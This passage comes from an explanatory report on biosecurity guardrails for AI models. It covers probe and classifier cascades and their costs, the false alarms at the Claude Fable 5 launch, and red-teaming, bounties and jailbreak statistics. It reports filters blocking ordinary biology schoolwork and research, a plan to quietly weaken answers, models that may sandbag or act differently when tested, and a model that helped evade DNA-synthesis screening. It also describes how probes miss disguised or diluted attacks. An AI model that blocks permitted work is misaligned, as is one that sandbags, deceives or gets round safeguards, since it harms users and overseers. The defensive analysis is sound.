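If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, and a system that blocks anything above zero would let the exchange through. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads the main model's activations, while the classifier reads the text. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

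In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so it would block 500 in a million. If the probe uses almost no compute, the system averages about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows, with the cost of the old two-classifier design set at 100:

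| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities (attempts) | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 (695,000) | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 (226,000) | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 (569,000) | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 (198,000) | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

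If the old design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the chemical-weapons version did, the new one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers measured somewhat different systems, but the drop is large enough that the details hardly matter.

The robustness figures are less reliable. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that the final system is better than the two before it. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, and the four systems did not all guard the same model. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without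 getting all eight answers, but its one high-risk vulnerability took only 30 hours to find.

The refusal rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable, although Cunningham and colleagues set their 0.05% against the earlier paper's 0.38%, which suggests a fall of almost 90%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals from a chemical-weapons filter on a different model, measured across just 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that a CBRN filter flagged. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the progress between the two papers was therefore in reducing the compute needed.

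### How OpenAI and Google screen traffic

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage applies a simpler test. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a more expensive model judges whether it is dangerous. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that OpenAI had already introduced a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for o3 and o4-mini, which detected requests about dangerous materials and instructed the model to withhold advice. A reasoning monitor is likely to be slow and expensive to run, so it makes sense to reserve it for a fraction of traffic.

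Recognising biology is much easier than recognising an attack, so a small model can probably do it reliably. How much compute this saves depends on the users. If 3% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology (an invented figure), the more compute-intensive monitor runs on only 3% of exchanges. On a product for life scientists, it might run on 90%, and the topic filter would save little. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of an attack instead, so it should send a smaller share of a biologist's ordinary work to the monitor, although it also tends to flag harmless science, which reduces that advantage.

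Google DeepMind has published detailed work on probes, which it says informed the probes it now runs on Gemini. In that work, Kramár and colleagues tested filters for hacking requests, not biology, and only on users' messages, not the model's replies. They expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse, but their error rates don't show how well a biology filter would perform.

Kramár and colleagues' most useful finding is about very long prompts, which can run to a million tokens when a user pastes in a large body of code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts, because a short dangerous request hardly changes the average of so much harmless text. A running average, which Anthropic researchers had proposed earlier, missed under 2% but wrongly flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, probably because a longer text gives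 the score more chances to spike. Kramár and colleagues did better with a probe that learns which tokens to emphasise and takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but multiplied the cost of training by 22. Cunningham and colleagues cut all texts to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes, so the risk to Anthropic's system from longer prompts is hard to judge from what they published. A filter that does well on conversations of ordinary length may need separate testing before it goes into a product that accepts whole books or databases.

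Google's cascade also relies on its probe more than Anthropic's does. The system accepts any confident classification from the probe, whether harmful or harmless, and a language model decides only the uncertain cases. One such cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so it is safer to conclude only that the cascade did about as well.

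No cheap design solved the problem of jailbreaks. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise the attacks, their chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers do not claim to have made such attacks much harder, and they suggest using probes alongside other defences, including measures that target users instead of individual prompts.

### The costs that do not shrink

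Computing was the easiest cost to reduce because it depends on how much text a classifier reads, while most of the other costs depend on people.

Experts have to decide what counts as dangerous and check the generated examples for wrong labels. Even BioTIER's few hundred prompts took fifteen specialists to write. A developer also has to revisit these judgements whenever it changes what the filter should block.

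Attack testing is also a recurring expense. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in their first contest, not counting the staff time spent screening 800 applications and reading the reports. Cunningham and colleagues ran further campaigns for each new design. They found that automated tests speed up progress between campaigns but cannot replace them, because a team that relies on a fixed set of synthetic attacks may build a filter that stops only those attacks.

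The amount of human review grows with traffic. OpenAI blocks responses that its filters consider unsafe, then starts an automated review and brings in people when necessary. Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At 100 million exchanges a day, the illustrative figure used earlier, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000 flags. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. A cheaper classifier would not reduce the number of flags. The developer has to raise fewer flags or let software sort them, and the software will sometimes discard a case that a person would have pursued.

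Connecting a filter to a product also takes a great deal of engineering. During Anthropic's first contest, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the text and the fault was in the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement and recommend testing the whole system. They credit three people as core developers of the probe and fourteen with building the infrastructure for probes and classifiers.

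Each new model also requires more work. A separate classifier reads text, so it can often guard a new model without much change. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, and the same numbers mean something different in the next. Training a new probe takes fairly little data and computing. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their labelled exchanges, and could train several versions at once on the same activations. But the developer also has to choose new thresholds, check for false alarms and invite people to attack the system again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each stage of development and release. The company says its new requirements, which also cover how the model itself behaves, slow the pace of releases.

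The published figures are not enough to work out the total cost of running a filter. Cunningham and colleagues report computing costs relative to their earlier systems, and Kramár and colleagues report them relative to a language model doing the same job. Cunningham and colleagues do not state how many milliseconds their filter adds to a reply, how many people maintain it or how many hours reviewers spend on what it flags. A probe should add very little delay, but an exchange sent on to a separate classifier may take longer. A company budgeting for a similar system could estimate its computing costs from these papers but would have to guess its staff costs.

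### What this means for a small developer

A small company can afford to run a probe but may not be able to afford everything needed to make it good, because those costs are about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. Spread over a year, Anthropic's $95,000 in rewards would come to almost ten cents per exchange for a company handling a million exchanges a year, and a few millionths of a dollar for one handling 100 million a day.

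Low traffic also makes a filter harder to tune. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain two or three flags, which is too few to tell whether a change has doubled the rate of false alarms. The developer would need 200,000 conversations to see about 100 flags. It could use a public collection of chats instead, as Anthropic's researchers do when setting thresholds, but those chats may be very different from its own customers' questions.

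*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes a simpler guardrail for Llama-3-8B, a small model with public weights. It works mainly by matching requests against lists of biological keywords. Meng and Zhang tested it on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. With a medium-sized list, it caught 18 of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked two harmless ones. With the longest list, it caught 22 but wrongly blocked 13. They had more success when they also trained the model to refuse, which cut the share of successful attacks from 59.7% to 3.0% on a larger test set of their own. But that was a weaker test than months of attacks by people hoping to win $35,000.

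For many small developers, the best choice is probably to build on a large company's model and rely on the filter that comes with it. The large company then decides what gets blocked, which may be a problem if the product is for biologists. A developer that runs its own model could start with a public classifier such as HaloGuard, but would have to write a fuller definition of dangerous biology. It could also train a probe, since it has access to the activations, and ask a specialist organisation to test the result. How much of this is worthwhile depends on the model. One well below the capability thresholds may need little beyond refusal training, while one that approaches them poses the same danger whatever the size of its developer.

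## Keeping false alarms tolerable

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks it. Some harmless requests score higher than some dangerous ones, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. In a hypothetical example, a low threshold catches 99 of 100 dangerous test prompts but wrongly blocks 3% of harmless biology questions, while a higher one wrongly blocks only 0.2% but catches only 90 of the dangerous prompts. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

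### Why almost every flag is wrong

The hypothetical service from earlier handles 100 million conversations a day, so a flag rate of 0.05% produces 50,000 flags a day. If ten of those conversations are truly dangerous and the filter catches all ten, one flag in 5,000 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could raise only ten false alarms a day, or one for every ten million harmless conversations. The lowest flag rate in Anthropic's comparison of its own systems was about one in 2,800.

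A filter that is nearly always wrong can still be worth running. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm that blocking it would prevent and C the cost of blocking a harmless one, then blocking makes sense when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With one flag in 5,000 right, the filter does more good than harm if a missed danger is at least 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A pandemic would easily meet that condition. But H should include only the harm that the block prevents, which is less if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. A filter can also be worthwhile on average even when some of its flags are not. If the developer lowers the threshold and gets 20,000 more flags but catches no more dangerous conversations, the extra flags only add false alarms.

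Some users also get far more false alarms than others. In the same invented service, suppose that 1% of conversations concern biology and that the filter flags only those. It then blocks 50,000 of a million biology conversations, or 5%. Someone who has twenty such conversations a week, each with the same 5% risk, has a 64% chance of at least one block that week. People who never discuss biology have none, and the developer's dashboard still shows a block rate of 0.05% across all conversations.

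Some false alarms are deliberate, since Anthropic's safety margin blocks probably harmless requests in case the classifier has misjudged them. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, for cybersecurity, that an attacker who gets only a little way past the filter reaches answers that were probably harmless anyway. These false alarms affect people whose ordinary work falls inside the margin.

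### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used an unusually wide safety margin when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), most requests to the new model about biology and chemistry would be redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected its filters for all subjects together to redirect requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

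The change came about because Anthropic was now worried about well-resourced teams as well as novices, a concern it describes in the model's *System Card* (2026). In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Six pairs are too few to prove much, but the result suggested that the model could partly replace scarce expertise. An expert team's questions look like professional research, so a filter meant to stop such a team will also block a lot of professional research.

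It also stopped schoolwork. An unnamed tester's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them. Fable's filter blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
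| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The tester stresses that the filter appeared stricter on school biology than on virology. With 15 questions in each set, that difference could easily be chance, though the difference between biology and philosophy is unlikely to be.

Larger tests found the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several independent evaluators. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as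 failures.

Scientists complained within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quoted Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation. Famulare reported that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus on the first turn, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Anthropic's filters may have been reacting to the model's stored memory of him. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including stored memory, and an epidemiologist's memory file might well mention many pathogens. Famulare said that no files were in the session, but he did not mention memory. If memory was the cause, the filter was in effect blocking him for his profession. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Claburn that the safeguards were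 too strict.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended the model for a reason unrelated to biology. The US government had imposed export controls after Amazon researchers got past the cybersecurity filter. The complaints resumed when the model returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected examples, including ones about mitochondria and open questions in cancer research.

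### The August retuning

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one trained on a rewritten constitution. Anthropic reported that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products in its own testing, and it expected the most improvement in everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and API first, and the versions of Fable sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a time, the same question could therefore get different treatment depending on where a customer had bought the model.

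Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained largely blocked, and blocked requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic still advised against using Fable for professional biology or drug development, so those users had to wait for a vetted access programme.

Anthropic's defence, that a broad filter allowed an earlier release, is fairly strong. Programmers got the new model sooner, and biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 instead still had the best model Anthropic had offered the public until then. The biologists' loss was mostly relative to what other people were getting, though The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions reports of sessions stopping mid-task. But the defence depends on the broad filter being temporary, and it has not been temporary for professional researchers.

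The retuning is harder to judge because Anthropic published no false-negative rate or outside test with it. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

The 85% drop in fallbacks could have come with or without a loss of protection. Suppose the old classifier raised 1,000 flags, 100 on content that Anthropic means to block and 900 on harmless questions, and the new one raises 150 (again, invented figures). If the new classifier still catches all 100, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 50. If it catches only 60, false alarms have fallen to 90, but it now misses 40 requests that the old one stopped. Anthropic attributes the drop to a classifier that is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and the rewritten constitution makes that plausible. But Anthropic's diagram also shows a narrower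 safety margin, which probably means less protection against weak jailbreaks.

Anthropic disclosed more when it retrained the cybersecurity filter in June. It reported that the new version blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time and flagged more harmless coding requests as a result. The filter also had some outside review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new versions, though Anthropic gave only a one-line summary of the Center's verdict.

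The most useful missing figure is what percentage of a fixed set of dangerous prompts each version of the biology classifier flags. The set need not be enormous, because a classifier that misses none of 300 prompts probably misses fewer than 1% of similar prompts (with 95% confidence). If it missed none of the 249 prompts in BioTIER's top tier, the limit would be about 1.2%. Those prompts are direct questions, so Anthropic would also need to repeat the comparison with disguised ones, where a narrower margin is most likely to matter.

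Reading a sample of real traffic would not be a substitute. If the hypothetical service missed two of its ten dangerous conversations, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged biology conversations would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one of them.

Anthropic could report the flag rate separately for students, doctors and laboratory biologists. It would also have to define what it counts as a false alarm. Anthropic uses "false positive" for a flag on content outside the filter's scope, and dual-use research is inside that scope. So when the filter blocks a virologist's routine question, Anthropic can count the block as correct even though the question was harmless. That may be part of why Anthropic could list biology in September among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

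There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this private, since attackers could learn from a miss rate for each topic which topics the guardrails miss most often. They would learn very little from an overall rate, though, and an outside organisation could check the details without publishing them.

### What to do with a flagged request

How many false alarms users will tolerate depends on what the developer does after a flag. The developer can refuse, fall back to a weaker model, give a safe partial answer or ask a person to review the request.

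A refusal leaves the user with no answer. That is an annoyance for someone chatting, but it may stop software that calls a model. In the unnamed tester's trial, each block came back as an error, and the tester warned that one error could halt a larger job split among several agents. For developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface, a blocked request ends in a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

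An attacker learns from a refusal which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic tries to make repeated attempts expensive by charging for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is small, so at Fable's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 200,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $2,000. It may deter automated probing more than it deters determined attackers, and honest users also pay it when their requests are blocked.

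Falling back to a weaker model disrupts the user less than a refusal. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and a user asking about giraffes might never notice the difference between models. The switch matters more in long technical tasks. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model, and a user who switches back may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports one test of long tasks in which the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable completed the task alone and 17.6% when Opus took over. These were different tasks, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

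A visible fallback gives an attacker the same signal as a refusal, plus any answer the weaker model gives. It is safe only if the weaker model has adequate guardrails and is less capable in the dangerous field. Anthropic can offer a fallback because it has a model it considers safe enough for these questions. The option gets less attractive as the fallback model improves, and Anthropic has already moved its biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A developer whose second-best model is nearly as good as its best gains little protection from the switch.

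Hiding the flag would keep attackers from knowing they had been flagged. Anthropic tried this at launch for a different category, requests about developing advanced AI models. Users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, whereas biology flags came with a notice (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can be narrower and quicker to build. In biology, hidden weakening could cause harm, because a researcher might unknowingly base an experiment on a degraded answer, or a doctor might use one to treat a patient.

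A safe partial answer, like the ones OpenAI's models give the general public by default, is more honest if the model makes clear that it is leaving something out. Such an answer may be all a student wanted but useless to a working biologist, who usually knows the general picture already. An attacker may find it harder to interpret than a refusal, since a vague answer could mean that the model is holding back or that it does not know. But partial answers still reveal some information, and a patient attacker can collect many of them. The main model usually has to decide what to leave out, so a jailbreak that overcomes its training may recover the omitted details.

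Human review gives the best judgement but takes the longest. If the developer holds the reply until somebody has read the exchange, the user has to wait, and an attacker can infer from the delay that a guardrail has triggered. If the developer reviews the exchange afterwards, the user doesn't wait and an attacker may notice nothing until the account is closed, but the attacker will already have the answer. Users also lose some privacy under review. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks and partly to find false alarms, and logs any human access to it. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept its private questions under that rule.

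Falling back to a weaker model seems the best of these options for a wide safety margin, where nearly every user is harmless and a slightly worse answer does little damage. It is a poor choice for the most dangerous questions, which the weaker model should refuse as well. There are too few human reviewers to read every flag, so a developer would do better to reserve them for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

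### Signs of a badly set threshold

The first sign that a filter is flagging too many harmless questions in one field is usually a cluster of complaints from that profession. In June, an epidemiologist and an immunologist complained while the overall fallback rate still looked modest. Complaints are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because people share the funniest failures. A developer can check by running harmless questions from each field through the filter after every change. The unnamed tester ran only 120 such questions. The results need to be broken down by field, because an average would hide a filter that flags 100% of biology questions and 0% of philosophy questions.

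Some users leave instead of complaining. NDTV Profit reported threats to cancel subscriptions, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz announced that he would waste no more time on the model. Another user advertised a different AI service that would discuss vaccines and "natural cures". Such departures reduce revenue, and they reduce safety if people move to a model with weaker guardrails. They can also make the filter look better, because biologists who have given up no longer trigger it. A developer that sees its flag rate fall should therefore check whether the number of biology conversations has fallen too.

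A third sign is a queue of flags too long for reviewers to clear. At two minutes each, a reviewer in the invented service would read 240 flags a day and find a dangerous conversation about once every 21 working days. Few people stay alert under those conditions. Reviewers may start closing cases by habit, or managers may let software close them, and the filter then keeps inconveniencing users without helping to catch attackers.

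All these signs indicate that the threshold is too strict. A threshold that is too loose produces hardly any signs, because users don't complain when the model answers a dangerous question. A developer that adjusts its filter mainly in response to users will therefore tend to loosen it. The developer will then learn what the filter misses only by attacking it or paying others to do so.

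## Testing whether the guardrails hold

To find out what its guardrails miss, a developer first decides what kind of attacker they should stop. It then tests each layer alone and all the layers together, brings in experts to attack the whole system, and checks how useful the model remains to someone who gets past the guardrails. Finally, it fixes the weaknesses the testers found and tests again.

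### Which attacker, and what counts as winning

Anthropic designed its first biology classifiers mainly to stop novices, and with Claude Fable 5 it began to worry about well-resourced teams too. The two groups differ in skill, money, patience and how much of an answer they need before they can work out the rest. A filter that takes an expert seven hours to defeat would probably stop a novice working alone but would barely slow a funded team.

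Testers also use different definitions of a successful attack. Anthropic's paid programme counted an attack as high-risk if it got more than five of eight forbidden answers. OpenAI's main bounty prize requires a single prompt that gets every answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks developers' systems with their cooperation, looks for attacks that work across many requests and leave the answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's. A system could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail Anthropic's. An expert attacker who lacks only one detail could get it without meeting any of these definitions.

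### Testing the model without its classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacks on the main model with the production classifiers switched off. One test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and hacking, which automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused a high share of them, and the earlier models refused fewer. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were bound to score low on prompts designed to beat them. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of training.

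A second test used attackers that read the model's replies and adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI gave each attacker a budget of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood all of them. This is much harder than withstanding an average attack. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting a hundred, assuming the attempts are independent. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test.

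Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a search of more than 2,700 records of the institute's own tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. The search found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models, all now old, noticed that they were under evaluation and acted differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), suspects that OpenAI's newer model held back in biology tests. He points out that one outside evaluator found large gains in ability while others found mixed or weak results. Differences between the tests could also explain that pattern. In refusal tests, the worry is instead that a model will refuse more when it suspects a test, and so look safer than it is.

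### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 2 December 2026, is the clearest public example of why the layers need separate tests. OpenAI supplied several variants of the same underlying model with different guardrails. One had its biology classifiers switched off but kept whatever refusal behaviour the model had learned. A "railfree" variant had neither classifiers nor trained refusals. Others had the full production guardrails.

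SecureBio's outside assessment took less than three weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November, OpenAI sent updated versions of the configurations it planned to launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later, on 17 November.

The most important result came from Advanced Screening Evasion, a benchmark of whether an AI agent can get around DNA-synthesis screening. SecureBio measured how often each variant refused:

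| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, after OpenAI's fix | 100% |
| Full production guardrails (three configurations) | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this benchmark with their classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost entirely stopped refusing. In some cases it replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. SecureBio considers this less directly risky than using the real sequence, but warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

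The production variants refused throughout the assessment because the classifiers blocked the requests before the model's own behaviour could affect the result. Testing only the finished product would have shown a 100% refusal rate both before and after the fix, giving testers no reason to suspect that the model behind the classifiers would comply.

If attackers send 10,000 dangerous requests and the classifiers miss 100, a model that refuses 2.1% of what reaches it would answer about 98 of those 100. A model that refuses 99% would answer one, provided that requests that get past the classifiers are no more likely than others to get past the model. The classifiers' score would be the same in both cases. SecureBio says the difference could become visible after launch if somebody jailbreaks the classifiers or if OpenAI turns them off for users with trusted access.

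The railfree variant gives an idea of how much the guardrails were holding back. It scored 69.8% on the screening-evasion benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the first variant with classifiers off scored about 61% on the questions it did not refuse, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio saw gains on some biology tests and losses on others, with no distinct jump in ability. Safety therefore regressed without a matching leap in capability, and a developer that strengthened its testing only when a model became more capable might have missed the lapse in refusals.

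OpenAI responded quickly, and the updated variant refused every request. How general the repair was is harder to know, because the model may have learned to refuse help with evading screening in any form, or only to recognise requests that resemble this benchmark. OpenAI also wrote in the model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, that it had adjusted the refusal boundary for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance decline, though this may or may not be the same repair.

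SecureBio has rules meant to make a narrow repair harder. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* commits it to keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It gives developers only summary statistics, so that they cannot work on particular questions, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. Developers see reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. Some companies pay SecureBio to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses this and does not accept payment that depends on the result. It still relies on the developer for access to the variants, and it could not have found the problem without the variant that had its classifiers off.

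Evaluators should report which safeguard layers were on when they measured a refusal rate. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's biological filter off throughout, so its results describe the model and not what ordinary customers could get. The 66% refusal rate that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.6 Sol also came from a version without system filters, while the rates above 90% for the best models came from versions with them, so part of the gap reflects the missing filters.

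### How long experts need

Benchmarks contain known attacks. Expert red-teamers also invent new ones, and the simplest measure of a guardrail's strength is how long they take to get past it.

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. The attacks were about equally effective, with the first model complying 98% of the time and the second 89%. The Institute attributes the longer time to extra layers of safeguards, including refusal training and classifiers, and to faster repair of newly found jailbreaks.

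This is good evidence that guardrails can improve a great deal in half a year. But the two times measure somewhat different work, because the experts used an already public jailbreak on the first model and had to develop a new one for the second. If somebody published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might again need only minutes until the developer fixed the weakness. The seven hours therefore matter less to a novice who can wait for someone else to develop a jailbreak.

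The improvement was also uneven. Among recent models, the experts took 30 minutes to find a universal biological jailbreak for one developer's system and about ten times as long for another's. Within a single model, they needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards for a type of misuse outside biology and five hours for biology. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. In a separate set of attacks on AI agents, general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness between models, and the Institute attributes the rest mainly to how much effort developers put into defence.

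By December 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It warns that getting a model to comply does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. It also expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to find such a jailbreak. The Institute sees strong guardrails mainly as a way to lengthen the time between when a dangerous capability appears and when anyone can use it cheaply. Other defences, such as DNA-synthesis screening, could improve in that time.

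The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak may become a less useful measure of a guardrail's strength as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the difficulty of an attack depends on the computing power required and on how many attempts a developer allows before closing the account.

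Much less is public about what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found in biology. Cunningham and colleagues thank the center, the UK institute and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but they do not report what any of the three found, including whether the attacks succeeded.

### Bounties

A bounty opens testing to people the developer would not have thought to hire. OpenAI ran its first one for biology with ChatGPT agent, announcing it in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) on the day the product launched, with ten levels for a jailbreak to clear. The terms have changed since:

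| Model | Main challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (from August 2025) | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 (from April 2026) | One prompt that gets answers to five questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.6 and later (from July 2026) | A universal jailbreak for OpenAI's set challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several prompts. The winning prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation, so the challenge tested the whole system. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the 2025 programme's $25,000 prize, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward. The increase also applied to GPT-5.5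 until its testing period ended on 27 July.

The reward affects who takes part. The only attack that got all eight answers from Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours. For that much work, a $25,000 reward would pay $250 an hour to someone certain of winning, but an average of $25 an hour to someone who expected a one-in-ten chance. Skilled security researchers can usually earn more elsewhere. Doubling the reward should attract more of them, though paying only the first person to succeed completely still discourages anyone who thinks a rival is ahead.

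OpenAI's announcements give the terms of its bounties but not the number of participants, the hours they spent or whether anyone won. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether nobody won a bounty or somebody won and OpenAI then fixed the problem. The larger reward is consistent with either. OpenAI could publish the number of serious attempts, the best partial result and the time it took to fix each problem without revealing how any attack worked. Anthropic published similar figures for its early contest.

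Even a well-publicised bounty that nobody wins is limited evidence that the guardrails hold, because a well-resourced attacker may try harder than the participants did. Experts outside Anthropic's paid programme broke the two-classifier cascade after it had withstood everyone in the programme.

### How much one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can prove

Anthropic's rate of vulnerabilities per attempt looks more precise than a bounty result. It fell from 0.019 per thousand attempts for the company's oldest system to 0.005 for its newest, which makes the newest look almost four times as strong.

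But the newer rate comes from a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which makes it very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which testers would find one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time. That happens when they should expect to find 5.57, and 5.57 divided by 198 thousand attempts is 0.028 per thousand. The lower limit is the rate at which they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time. They should then expect to find 0.025, or about 0.0001 per thousand. The same method gives these intervals for all four of Anthropic's systems:

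| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
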